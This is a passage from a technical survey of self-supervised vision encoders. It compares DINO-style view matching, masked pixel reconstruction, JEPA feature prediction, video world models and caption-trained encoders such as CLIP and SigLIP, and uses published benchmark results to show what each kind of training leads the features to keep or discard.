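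From each image, the program cuts two large "global" crops, each covering between 32% and 100% of the area, and eight small "local" crops covering between 5% and 32%. It also recolours and blurs them at random. The teacher receives only the global crops and the student receives all ten. A head on each network turns its features into probabilities over many thousands of learned categories that have no names. The student's loss is the cross-entropy

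−(t₁ log p₁ + t₂ log p₂ + …)

where the t's are the teacher's probabilities for one crop and the p's are the student's for another. From a crop that shows only an ear, the student has to produce what the teacher produced from most of the cat.

Gradient descent updates only the student's weights. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and move a small fraction of the way towards them after each step.

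This arrangement can collapse in two ways. The networks could put every image in the same category, or spread the probability evenly over all categories for every image. DINO prevents the first by subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs, so that no category can dominate. It prevents the second by using a low temperature, which concentrates the teacher's probabilities. LeJEPA, a later method, replaces these techniques with an explicit requirement on how the features are distributed.

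DINO is usually applied to vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide. These networks output one list of features for each patch, the *dense features*, and another for the whole image. The loss above uses only the whole-image features. DINOv2 added a patch-level loss called iBOT, which is a form of masked prediction. The program hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's outputs at those positions.

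Sunagad and colleagues trained over 20 variants on ImageNet to find out which components matter. They measured nearest-neighbour classification and part matching. Part matching tests whether the patch most similar to a point on one object, such as a cat's left ear, lies close to the left ear in a picture of another cat.

| Training | Classification | Part matching |
|---|---|---|
| Full DINOv2 method | 80.4% | 42.5% |
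| No patch-level loss | 79.1% | 32.0% |
| No patch-level loss or local crops | 72.4% | 31.2% |
| Recoloured copies of one crop | 22.4% | 20.1% |
| Crops from two images of the same category | 31.0% | 7.3% |
| Patch-level loss only | 1.8% | 6.8% |

Most of the encoder's ability to match parts comes from training on two large crops of the same image. Changing the colours while keeping the crop in the same place contributes much less. Part matching nearly disappears when the encoder is trained on pairs of different images from the same category, even though those images do belong together. Adding the patch-level loss improves the features considerably, but training with that loss alone produces almost nothing useful.

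The best crop size also depends on the task. When both crops covered a fixed share of the image, classification was best at 40%, part matching at 60%, and matching points between photographs of the same object at 72%. Depth estimation, pose estimation, tracking and segmentation all did best at 60% or more. Tuning crop size for ImageNet accuracy therefore gives these other tasks worse features.

### How much recolouring matters with more data

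Many experiments on the choice of edits used small datasets. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) trained DINOv2 on up to 142 million images and varied the edits. With the usual edits, a linear probe on ImageNet reached 84.4%. A second version still recoloured images at random, but gave all views of an image the same recolouring, and reached 84.0%. A third used only crops and hidden patches, with no recolouring, flipping, blurring or random rescaling, and reached 83.4%.

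When Moutakanni and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone, giving matching views the same recolouring lowered accuracy by only a little over a point, but removing recolouring altogether lowered it much more. They conclude that random edits help mainly by acting as extra training data, and that forcing the encoder to ignore them matters less.

This is the best evidence against the idea that these methods work because of hand-picked invariances. The choice of views still matters, since cropping remains, and Sunagad and colleagues found that crop size and displacement have large effects.

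The usual edits weaken information about colour in the encoder's features, but they don't necessarily erase it. If recolouring removed colour from the features, leaving it out should help with identifying species. But on a large species dataset, the encoder trained with the usual edits scored 73.6%, and the one trained on crops alone scored 71.4%. The encoder's features may keep some of what the edits vary because the loss applies to the output of the projection head, which engineers discard. Moutakanni and colleagues compared features across 16 edited versions of each image. Their average similarity was 0.69 after training with the usual edits and 0.56 after training on crops alone, while full invariance would give 1.

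Effects on other tasks were hard to predict. On traffic signs, accuracy was 80.3% with the usual edits, 76.3% with only cropping and rescaling, and 85.1% with only cropping. On logos, cropping alone was the worst of the three. *No Free Lunch in Self Supervised Representation Learning* (Bendidi and colleagues, 2023), which Moutakanni and colleagues cite, found that the benefit of an edit depends on the class.

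Choosing an invariance by hand makes more sense when people know which variation the model should ignore. For example, pathologists stain tissue to examine it, and the colours differ between laboratories. Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, trained a DINO-style encoder on 500 million small images of stained tissue. Besides making the usual edits, they separated each crop into its two stains and a remainder, then randomly changed the strength of each.

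They then tested whether an image's nearest neighbours showed the same kind of tissue from a different hospital, using an index on which higher is better. HERO averaged 0.892 over three datasets, compared with 0.861 for the best earlier encoder, which was trained on about five times as many slides. On one breast cancer dataset the scores ranged from 0.019 to 0.836, and most of the encoders grouped images by hospital before grouping them by whether cancer had spread. Li and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't separate the effects of training data, architecture and training method, so the stain edits may explain only part of the improvement.

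### DINOv3: choosing the images

The choice of training images also affects what features contain. For DINOv3, released in August 2025, Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They used DINOv2 features to group similar images into clusters, then sampled across the clusters to balance common and rare subjects, which left 1.689 billion images. They added images that resembled those in selected existing datasets, as well as several public datasets in full. One training batch in ten came entirely from ImageNet.

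They compared the four sets of images in shorter training runs. On identifying species, features learned from the unfiltered images scored 70.1%, compared with 81.3% for the clustered images, 86.0% for the images resembling existing datasets, and 87.0% for the final mixture. On retrieving photographs of Paris landmarks, the clustered images did better than those resembling existing datasets (85.2 against 82.7), and the unfiltered images scored 63.3. Differences of this size, with the training method unchanged, are much larger than the difference Moutakanni and colleagues found when they removed recolouring on their largest dataset.

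Siméoni and colleagues describe self-supervised features as "not biased toward any specific supervision or task". This is true of the loss in that it uses no labels. But they selected part of the data to cover "visual concepts relevant for downstream tasks", so their expectations about future tasks influenced training through the choice of images.

### When whole-image and dense features compete

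DINOv3's largest encoder has 6.7 billion weights, about six times as many as DINOv2's. Siméoni and colleagues trained it with the whole-image loss, the patch-level loss and a smaller term that spreads the features of a batch apart. They kept the learning rate constant so that they could keep training for as long as results improved.

Results on ImageNet improved throughout the million steps of this first phase. Results on segmentation, which requires assigning each part of an image to a category, got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below their early level. At 200,000 steps, a patch's features resembled those of related patches nearby, but by 600,000 steps they also resembled those of many unrelated patches. Meanwhile, each patch's features kept growing more similar to the whole-image features.

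Plausibly, each patch's features were coming to summarize the whole scene. If the features of a patch of grass mean roughly "dog in a park", that may help to classify the photograph, but it makes the dog's outline harder to find. Further training kept improving the information about the whole scene while damaging the information about each patch, and both are useful for many tasks.

The remedy, *Gram anchoring*, holds the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from before the decline. Let X_S be a table of the student's features with one row per patch, each row scaled to length 1, and X_G the same table for the earlier checkpoint. The added loss is

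L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

The Gram matrix X Xᵀ lists the similarity of every pair of patches, and the loss adds up the squared differences between the current model's matrix and the earlier checkpoint's. Suppose two patches show a dog and one shows grass. In the earlier checkpoint, the dog patches had a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to the grass. If one dog patch now has a similarity of 0.6 to the grass and the other similarities are unchanged, that pair differs by 0.5. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so the loss is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5.

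The features themselves can still change. For example, rotating them all together leaves every similarity the same and so adds no penalty. *GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same similarities to refine a frozen DINOv3, contrasts this with a penalty on each patch's features.

Siméoni and colleagues added this loss only after a million steps, and dense tasks improved within the next 10,000. They then refined the method by feeding images at twice the resolution to the earlier checkpoint and shrinking its feature maps to fit, which made its similarities cleaner. With only a linear head, the segmentation score on ADE20k, a collection of scenes with 150 labelled categories, rose from 50.3 to 55.7. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over categories. ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%.

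That small loss suggests the encoder had enough capacity for both kinds of information, but continued training favoured one of them. Correcting this also depended on knowing about particular tasks, since the developers had to see segmentation scores fall before they could choose a checkpoint to use as an anchor. A checkpoint from a million steps into training worked worse because its patch similarities had already deteriorated.

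### What the frozen encoder can do

Siméoni and colleagues then trained task-specific networks on top of the frozen encoder. On object detection in COCO, the resulting system reached an average precision of 66.1, while the best competing system, whose encoder was fine-tuned for the task, reached 66.0. On segmentation in ADE20k, it scored 63.0, equal to the best fine-tuned system. Both DINOv3 scores combine predictions from several versions of each test image, and without this they are 65.6 and 62.6. Chen and colleagues reran the released segmentation system and obtained 62.55.

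Even with the encoder frozen, the detector had 100 million trainable weights and the segmentation system had 927 million, nearly as many as the whole DINOv2 encoder. With only a linear head, which tests the features more directly, DINOv3 scored 55.9 on ADE20k, compared with 49.5 for DINOv2 and 42.7 for the better of two leading encoders trained on captions.

Those caption-trained encoders were slightly better on ImageNet, where the best scored 89.3% to DINOv3's 88.4%. DINOv3 was much better at recognising particular landmarks in Oxford, scoring 60.7 against 32.7. This may be because captions rarely describe the details that distinguish one building from another, whereas DINOv3 learns from the images alone.

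A small experiment gives some idea of what the whole-image features leave out. In *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, Jensen (2026) took the 384 whole-image features that a small DINOv3 encoder computed for a photograph, then adjusted the pixels of a new image until its features matched. For an alpine landscape, the result had mountains, snow and a lake. Across several photographs, the reconstructions misplaced or duplicated objects and had stronger colours. Jensen attributes much of this to how the images were generated, so the experiment is only suggestive, but one would expect an encoder trained to match different crops to keep a scene's contents better than its layout.

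Work from the second half of 2026 still builds on DINOv3, and some of it finds that the dense features need further correction. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) reports a flaw in DINOv2 and DINOv3 that is only faint in the original DINO, and names it after pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in clouds. On a test of finding objects without labels, the raw features of a mid-sized DINOv3 encoder located an object correctly in 42.5% of images. Correcting the features based on the encoder's response to an image of random noise raised this to more than 62%.

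## Learning by predicting hidden or future parts of a scene

Training an encoder on matching views requires someone to choose which image edits it should ignore. Other objectives avoid most of that choice by hiding part of an image or video and training a network to predict it from the rest. Designers still have to choose between predicting the missing pixels, which are the obvious target, and predicting the features of the missing part, which many researchers argue for. This choice affects what information the network learns.

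### Restoring the missing pixels

A *masked autoencoder*, or MAE, cuts an image into patches and hides most of them at random, usually 75%. A 224-pixel image has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the encoder receives only 49 of them. A second network, the decoder, receives the features of these 49 patches, along with placeholders for the 147 hidden ones, and outputs a value for every hidden pixel. Englert and Dubbelman (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, write the loss as

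L_MAE = (1/|M|) Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖², summed over the hidden patches i in M

where xᵢ is the list of 768 colour values in patch i and x̂ᵢ is the decoder's guess.

Neighbouring patches tend to look alike, so if only a few were missing, the network could fill them in by copying nearby colours. When three quarters are missing, identifying what the visible patches belong to helps the network fill in the rest. The encoder is not in danger of collapsing to the same output for every image, because the decoder could not restore different images from identical outputs.

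Under this objective, information is important to the extent that it reduces pixel error, which depends on size and contrast but not on meaning. For example, getting 10,000 pixels of sky wrong by 5 brightness levels each adds 10,000 × 5² = 250,000 to the squared error. Leaving out a bird that covers 100 pixels and differs from the sky by 50 levels adds the same amount (100 × 50² = 250,000).

### Predicting the missing features

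A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, also hides part of the input, but it predicts only an encoder's output for that part. Yann LeCun proposed the general design in 2022. I-JEPA applies it to images, and V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 apply it to video.

Training uses three networks. The encoder f processes only the visible region x_C. The target encoder f̄, a slowly changing copy of f, processes the whole image x, and its features for each hidden block B_k are the target y_k. The predictor g receives the visible region's features and the position of a hidden block, and outputs a guess ŷ_k:

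y_k = f̄(x) at block B_k

ŷ_k = g(f(x_C), B_k)

L_JEPA = (‖ŷ₁ − y₁‖₁ + … + ‖ŷ_K − y_K‖₁) / K

The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. If a block's target features were (0.8, 0.1) and the predictor produced (0.6, 0.2), the loss on that block would be 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Englert and Dubbelman use this version of the loss.

Gradient descent changes only the encoder and the predictor. The target encoder's weights θ̄ follow the encoder's weights θ as a running average, as with the teacher in DINO:

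θ̄ ← m θ̄ + (1 − m) θ

With m = 0.99, for instance, the target encoder moves 1% of the way towards the encoder at each step. Collapse would lower this loss but not the pixel loss, and the slow target encoder stabilises training against it.

*The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) explains why the objective encourages the encoder to represent objects and their layout. Given the bonnet of a car, the predictor can guess the features of the hidden wheels only if the encoder's features indicate that there is a car. Fine random texture in the hidden block is unpredictable however good the encoder is, so target features that described it would only add to the loss. In pixel prediction, by contrast, the texture remains part of the target.

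In JEPA, information about the hidden part of a scene therefore counts as important if it can be predicted from the visible part, whether or not it is useful. For example, a dermatologist would need features that record moles, but the surrounding skin gives little indication of whether a hidden patch contains one, so these features tend to raise the loss. A masked autoencoder can't predict the mole either, but its targets are fixed, so leaving moles out of its features doesn't lower its loss.

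### The evidence against pixel targets

The best-known criticism of pixel targets is *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024). The paper uses principal component analysis, which breaks images into patterns and orders them by how much of the variation in pixel values each explains. In natural images, the top patterns are mostly broad areas of light and dark, and the bottom ones contain finer detail.

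They applied this to TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. They rebuilt every training and test image from only some of the patterns, then trained a classifier with labels on the rebuilt training images. With the top patterns, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, the classifier reached 45% test accuracy. With the bottom patterns, which explain only 20% (the two sets overlap), it reached 55%. The patterns that matter most for pixel error were therefore less useful for identifying what an image shows.

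Balestriero and LeCun also found that autoencoders learn the top patterns first and the bottom ones exponentially more slowly. This may be why masked autoencoders need such long training. Their accuracy is still rising after 1,600 passes through ImageNet, long after the restored images look convincing.

Autoencoders with equally low pixel error can learn good or poor features. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet categories, one with pixel error alone and one with an additional loss based on labels. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. An encoder with enough capacity can store both the broad patterns and the informative detail, but the pixel loss does little to make the detail easy to extract.

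Hiding patches reduces the problem. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, in a linear version of the model, training the network to remove Gaussian noise added to its input does not help with later tasks, whereas hiding patches can help. The benefit depends on the dataset and the patch size, and most forms of masking were harmful on some simple images without backgrounds. Choosing the right kind of masking without knowing the later task therefore remains difficult.

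Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, derive conditions under which reconstruction works better or worse than matching the features of two edited views of an image. The result covers JEPA only by analogy, because JEPA isn't trained by matching edited views. They analyse linear networks and images that vary in some directions that matter for later tasks (the signal) and others that don't (the noise). Without labels, the edits may have to imitate the noise closely enough for the encoder to learn to ignore it, however much data there is. Labels remove this requirement when data is unlimited.

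Their result becomes simple with one direction of signal and one of noise. Suppose the signal has variance s and the noise has variance n, and the ordinary edits disturb the signal with variance t but leave the noise alone. The edits must then also add imitation noise, with α² times the variance of the real noise, where

for reconstruction: α² > n(s + t)/s² − 1

for matching views: α² > t/s

If s = 1 and t = 0.5, matching views requires α² above 0.5, however strong the noise is. Reconstruction requires no imitation when n is 0.5, but α² above 5 when n is 4. The two requirements are equal when the noise is as strong as the signal. Reconstruction is therefore safer when irrelevant variation is weak and nobody knows which edits to use, and matching views is safer when irrelevant variation is strong.

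Van Assel and colleagues then compared deep networks on 100 ImageNet categories, with images corrupted by pixelation, noise or blur. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, linear-probe accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for MAE, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, another method based on matching views. This agrees with the theory, but the theory assumes it is already known which variation is irrelevant, and that depends on the task.

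### The case for pixels

*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replies that pixels contain information at every level, from colour and texture to objects and events, and that other prediction targets build in more human judgement about what to ignore. Its encoder, Pixio, is a masked autoencoder with several changes.

One change is a deeper decoder. In a large MAE encoder with 32 blocks of layers, the best features for later tasks appeared as early as the 20th block. Yang and colleagues suggest that the decoder was too weak to restore pixels, so the last part of the encoder was acting as a decoder too. They also hid patches in four-by-four groups, which makes copying from neighbours harder, and replaced the single whole-image output with eight. They trained the largest version on 2 billion web images, then trained a smaller encoder to imitate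 it, a process called distillation.

They compared that smaller encoder, which has 631 million weights, with a DINOv3 encoder that has 841 million. To compare them on depth, they froze the encoders and trained either a linear head or a larger one. For camera position, they trained a system that reconstructs indoor scenes in 3D.

| Encoder | Indoor depth error, linear head | Indoor depth error, larger head | Street depth error, linear head | Camera position score |
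|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.595 m | 0.465 m | 4.42 m | 65.6 |
| DINOv3 | 0.559 m | 0.320 m | 4.94 m | 68.5 |
| Pixio | 0.366 m | 0.268 m | 3.49 m | 80.5 |

Pixio's lead over DINOv3 in indoor depth estimation shrinks from 0.19 to 0.05 metres with the larger head. Much of the difference is therefore in how easily a simple head can read depth from the features, rather than in whether they contain that information. When Yang and colleagues trained the whole network for depth and tested it on unfamiliar datasets, the results were mixed, with DINOv3 ahead on street scenes. The two models were about equal on segmentation.

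These results do not contradict Balestriero and LeCun, who tested recognition. Yang and colleagues focus on depth, 3D reconstruction and segmentation, and argue that other kinds of model are now better suited to classification. Broad patterns of light and shade may help little in naming an object but still help in working out the shape of a room.

Yang and colleagues also criticise DINOv2 and DINOv3 for selecting training images that resemble benchmarks, and for repeating some benchmark images up to 100 times. They avoided both practices when training Pixio, but still made choices about content. They more often sampled images that were hard to restore, which reduces the share of product photographs. They also filtered out images with little variety of colour, which removes many pictures of text that would be useful for training an encoder to read scanned documents.

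### What video adds

Video contains information that a photograph seldom gives directly. The parts of a cup move together when someone lifts it, which shows where the cup ends and the table begins. When the camera moves sideways, near objects shift further across the image than distant ones, which indicates depth. An object that passes behind another and comes out the other side gives evidence that it continued to exist while hidden, which psychologists call object permanence. Object boundaries, depth and permanence all help in predicting missing parts of a video, so an encoder trained to do this may learn to represent them.

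But the future is harder to predict than a hidden patch. Yann LeCun considers predicting pixels a false problem, according to *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 on his lecture at that year's ECCV, a computer vision conference. If a camera is filming the corner of a room, the next frame depends on whether somebody walks in and whether the light changes, and the current frame does not contain that information. LeCun proposes letting the encoder discard unpredictable details and predicting the rest as features. He ended the lecture by recommending against further work on generative models.

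The example shows that predicting pixels exactly is often impossible, but not that attempting it produces bad features. Someone who pre-trains an encoder discards the decoder anyway, so blurred predictions matter only if they damage what the encoder learns. Predicting features doesn't remove the uncertainty either. *VJEPA* (2026) notes that V-JEPA still makes a single prediction. (VJEPA is a different method, which predicts a probability distribution.) If somebody may or may not enter the room, either V-JEPA's features have to leave that out or its predictor has to output a compromise between the two outcomes.

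### Pixels and features under equal resources

Published encoders differ in their data, size and length of training as well as in their objectives, so comparing them doesn't settle the dispute. In August 2026, Englert and Dubbelman published a comparison of objectives that holds most of the other factors constant. They trained every model on the Kinetics-700 video collection for 80,000 steps, using the same medium-sized image encoder. Image objectives used single frames. Video objectives used clips of eight frames and added a module after the encoder to combine information across frames. They then froze the models and trained small heads on top of them.

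| Pre-training objective | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (ADE20k) | Indoor depth error | Actions (SSV2) | Camera rotation | Point tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 62.2% | 25.0 | 0.97 | 49.5% | 45.2% | 66.0 |
| MAE, images | 42.7% | 10.2 | 1.20 | 47.8% | 86.2% | 70.3 |
| I-JEPA | 48.3% | 14.3 | 1.11 | 48.4% | 39.0% | 66.4 |
| MAE, video | 23.6% | 4.4 | 1.21 | 51.3% | 90.7% | 71.4 |
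| V-JEPA | 39.8% | 6.8 | 1.23 | 45.4% | 83.8% | 64.9 |

SSV2 (Something-Something V2) is a collection of short clips of people handling objects, in which the action often depends on the direction of movement.

Neither predicting features nor restoring pixels was better on every test. I-JEPA, which predicts features, did better than the image version of MAE, which restores pixels, on all six image tests, but MAE was far better at estimating how the camera had turned and better at tracking points. The video version of MAE did better than V-JEPA on all five video measures, while V-JEPA was much better at naming objects in still images. A plausible reason for MAE's advantage in estimating camera rotation is that the task requires knowing exactly where things are in the image. Training a model to restore pixels rewards that precision, whereas a feature can indicate "a car on the left" without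 it.

The comparison has limits. Training was short, and masked autoencoders are known to keep improving with longer training. Englert and Dubbelman matched the number of training steps, not the amount of computation. The image tests also leave out the module that combines frames, which held part of what the video models had learned. Without it, the video MAE's accuracy on Kinetics actions fell from 52.8% to 43.3%. MAE did worse than DINOv2 at estimating depth here, so Pixio's good depth results probably come partly from its scale and redesign, not only from its pixel target.

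Englert and Dubbelman also trained one model on the DINOv2 and video MAE objectives together. It scored 62.7% on ImageNet and 52.8% on SSV2, slightly better than either objective alone. On camera rotation it scored 81.6%, far above DINOv2 but below the video MAE, and it lost the video MAE's advantage in tracking. When they removed the module that combines frames, camera rotation fell to 53.3%, while accuracy on Kinetics actions barely changed. So in this model, the image encoder holds most of the information about what is happening, and the module that combines frames is essential for the geometry.

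This suggests that video pre-training might be necessary only for the part of a model that handles time. Orlova, Cavagnero and Dubbelman (2026), in *Towards Data-Efficient Video Pre-training with Frozen Image Foundation Models*, tested this by attaching new temporal modules to frozen image encoders and training them directly on tasks such as tracking. With DINOv3 as the encoder, the results were similar to those of RVM, a model pre-trained on about 8.4 million video clips. They found that frozen image encoders gave better spatial features than video pre-training did. However, they expect that surpassing the best video models on every task will require pre-training the temporal module on video too.

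### The Zero-shot World Model

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) train a network called the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) to predict pixels in video. The network receives one complete frame and a random 10% of the patches from another frame 150 to 450 milliseconds later, and is trained to predict the rest of the second frame. Each frame has 1,024 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, so the network receives about 102 patches of the second frame.

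The loss is squared pixel error, but the uneven split affects what the network has to learn. The first frame shows what everything looks like. The few patches from the second frame are too sparse to show this, but they indicate how the camera and the objects have moved. To restore the second frame, the network has to work out which parts of the first frame move together and copy their appearance to the right places.

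The revealed patches also partly address LeCun's objection. The first frame alone doesn't determine whether a hand will move left or right, but a patch containing part of the hand in its new position leaves little doubt. When Aw and colleagues revealed just 1% of the second frame, the error on patches that stayed hidden fell by 65%. Revealing 10% reduced it by about 90%.

The training videos came from BabyView, a set of 868 hours of recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by 34 children aged from about five months to five years. That is roughly three months of waking life. Aw and colleagues call the model trained on these videos BabyZWM. They also trained a version on 132 hours from a single child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months.

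### Reading out motion, depth and objects

Instead of training a head for each task, Aw and colleagues change the input slightly and look at how the prediction changes.

To find where a point has moved between two frames (its *optical flow*), the program paints a small white dot on the point in the first frame. It runs the predictor once with the dot and once without it, using the same revealed patches both times. The predictor has moved the dot to the place where the two predicted frames differ most.

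To estimate depth, the program applies the same procedure to two pictures taken at the same moment by cameras side by side. Near points shift more between the pictures than far ones, so the size of the shift shows which of two points is nearer.

To find an object's outline, the program copies a patch of the object to a new position, 25 to 35 pixels away, in an otherwise hidden second frame. It also shows the corners of the image in their original places, to indicate that the camera has not moved. The predictor fills in the rest. If the patch is part of a mug, the rest of the mug should move with it and the table should stay still. The program measures the flow between the original image and the prediction, and labels moving pixels as part of the object. It repeats this in eight directions and combines the results.

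Another test covers simple physics. The program gives the model a hand's upcoming position, and the model predicts what happens to the objects the hand touches, such as whether an object falls when the hand removes its support.

### Results and limits

For comparison, Aw and colleagues tested other encoders using a simpler procedure that also needs no labels. It matches patches with similar features across two frames or within one image. They also tested specialist systems trained with labels for each task.

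| Model and way of reading it | Points tracked correctly | Nearer point chosen | Overlap with true objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyZWM, changed inputs | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.496 |
| BabyZWM, matching features | 52.6% | 87.2% | 0.417 |
| DINOv3, matching features | 37.5% | 63.1% | 0.484 |
| V-JEPA 2, matching features | 29.3% | 46.6% | 0.252 |
| Best specialist given the same input | 62.5% | 100% | 0.622 |

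The 170-million-weight version of BabyZWM follows points between two frames nearly as well as the best specialist, without training on labelled examples of the task. A specialist tracker that can use the whole video reaches 74.5%. The depth result is less impressive than it looks, because the test has at most 164 pairs of points and the specialist that also uses two cameras made no mistakes. On outlines, DINOv3 overtakes BabyZWM, at 0.568, when given images at twice the resolution.

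V-JEPA 2's low scores show that this way of reading its features works badly, but the features may still contain the information. Its features for individual patches may be a weak point, though, since its 2026 successor, V-JEPA 2.1, has the subtitle "Unlocking dense features in video self-supervised learning" (cited in *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA*, 2026).

The physics test is fairly lenient, because a rough prediction passes as long as it is closer to the true outcome than to the starting frame. V-JEPA 2's predictions of the missing features passed 96% of the time. A larger BabyZWM, with a billion weights, scored 95% on the equivalent test with pixels. But a version of V-JEPA 2 that Aw and colleagues trained on the children's videos scored only 37%.

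Both the training and the readout contribute to ZWM's results. Aw and colleagues trained the same network with 90% of each frame hidden. When they read it out by changing its inputs, it scored 54.2% on tracking and 71.8% on depth, compared with 61.6% and 94.2% for the standard version. Hiding both frames equally doesn't concentrate the motion information in a few patches, so moving one patch has a less predictable effect.

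The single-child version did about as well as BabyZWM on most tasks, even when training went through the recordings only once, in order of the child's age. More varied video still helps. For a model with a billion weights, training on about 7,000 hours of video from the internet and research datasets raised tracking from 65.0% to 74.0% and the overlap with true objects from 0.500 to 0.610.

"Zero-shot" here means the model gets no labelled examples. The researchers still wrote a separate procedure for each task, based on their knowledge of how motion, depth and objects are related. Aw and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that evolution may have built comparable procedures into the brain. ZWM's training therefore provides information useful for several tasks, but someone who knows the task still has to work out how to extract it.

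The model also makes only one prediction, so when several outcomes are possible it averages them into a blur. It uses only two frames and has no memory beyond them, so it can't track an object that disappears for a while. The physics test leaves out object permanence for that reason. The model can outline an object such as a mug and predict that pushing one side will move the whole, but nothing in its training connects the object with the word "mug" or groups it with mugs that look different. Aw and colleagues suggest that combining the model with the speech children hear might supply concepts such as "mug".

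## Using captions, labels and other models to decide what is kept

Someone who captions a beach photograph "two dogs fighting over a stick" picks out what seems worth mentioning and leaves out the clouds and the height of the camera. Pre-training can use millions of such captions. It can also use labels for tasks that researchers consider important, or copy the features of encoders that already do well on those tasks. In each case, part of the training target comes from outside the image.

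### Matching images with captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), the best-known caption-based method. The researchers collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries, which included common words and phrases from English Wikipedia and the titles of its more popular articles. They took at most 20,000 pairs per query to balance common and rare subjects.

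CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each batch contains N = 32,768 images and their texts. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the features of image i and those of text j, the loss on pair i is

Lᵢ = −½ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ] − ½ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ]

This is InfoNCE with a caption as the second view. The left-hand term measures how well an image's caption can be identified from the image among all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand term measures how well the image can be identified from its caption. Radford and colleagues first trained the network to write each caption word for word. The network learned ImageNet's categories three times as fast when it predicted only which words a caption contained, and matching whole captions to images made learning another four times as fast.

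After training, the model can classify images using text descriptions instead of labelled examples. To sort cats from trucks, it compares each photograph's features with those of the phrases "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck" and picks the closer match. On ImageNet, this method was as accurate as the original ResNet-50, which had learned from 1.28 million labelled images.

The loss rewards the image encoder only for information that helps find the right caption. If captions never mention which way a dog is facing, encoding the direction does not help. Wang and colleagues' formula for the information that minimal features lose also applies here, with the caption as the second view.

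Even when captions mention a detail, learning it may lower the loss only a little. Suppose one caption in 10,000 is about dogs on a beach, so a batch of 32,768 contains about three. An encoder that recognises dogs and beaches can narrow the choice to those three, which lowers the loss by about 9.3. Counting the dogs can then lower it by at most another 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). In much the same way, the background in Tian and colleagues' videos kept the encoder from learning much about the digit.

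### Images that CLIP confuses

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for such losses. If CLIP gives nearly the same features to two images that plainly differ, those features must be missing something about at least one of the images. To find such pairs automatically, they compared CLIP with DINOv2, which learns without captions, and kept pairs whose similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP's features but below 0.6 in DINOv2's. They then looked at the pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

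People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. The researchers also tested multimodal language models, which receive an image encoder's features along with text. They gave credit for a pair only if both answers were right. Guessing would score 25%, and every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored less. If the features lack the information needed to tell the two images apart, a model will tend to give the same answer twice and get no credit, which would explain scores below chance.

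Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine kinds and tested ten caption-trained encoders on 15 pairs of each kind, this time by matching images to short descriptions. The largest encoder, with 5 billion weights, got 10 of the 15 pairs right for colour or appearance, but only 2 for orientation and 3 for written text. Larger encoders and more training data helped with colour and an object's condition, but not much with the other seven kinds. This may be because captions mention colour more often than direction.

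The test favored DINOv2 because Tong and colleagues selected image pairs that CLIP confuses and DINOv2 distinguishes. The results therefore don't show how often CLIP fails on ordinary images, and a search for the opposite would presumably have found pairs that DINOv2 confuses. When DINOv2's features replaced CLIP's in a multimodal model called LLaVA, the share of pairs answered correctly rose from 5.5% to 13.4%, but a score for following instructions fell from 81.8 to 68.5. Giving LLaVA both sets of features raised the share to 16.7% without lowering the instruction score.

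*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested more encoders on these pairs with a newer language model, and DINOv2 no longer had an advantage. It scored 47.3%, the same as SigLIP, a later caption-trained encoder from Google. SigLIP's successor, SigLIP 2, scored 44.0% at the same image size, only five pairs fewer. None of the encoders tested reached 50%, so captions cannot be the only reason these questions are hard for such models.

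### What later caption-trained encoders changed

Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, kept the captions but added other objectives. The basic SigLIP loss treats every combination of an image and a text in the batch as a separate yes-or-no question. If their similarity is s, the loss is

−log σ(ts + b) for a matching pair, and −log σ(−ts − b) for any other pair

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and t and b are learned numbers. Like CLIP's loss, it rewards only what helps to match captions.

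Tschannen and colleagues therefore attached a decoder that receives the features of each patch and is trained to write the caption, draw a box around whatever a given phrase describes, and describe the contents of a given box. An existing detector supplied the boxes. For the last fifth of training, they added self-distillation and masked prediction, much as in DINOv2.

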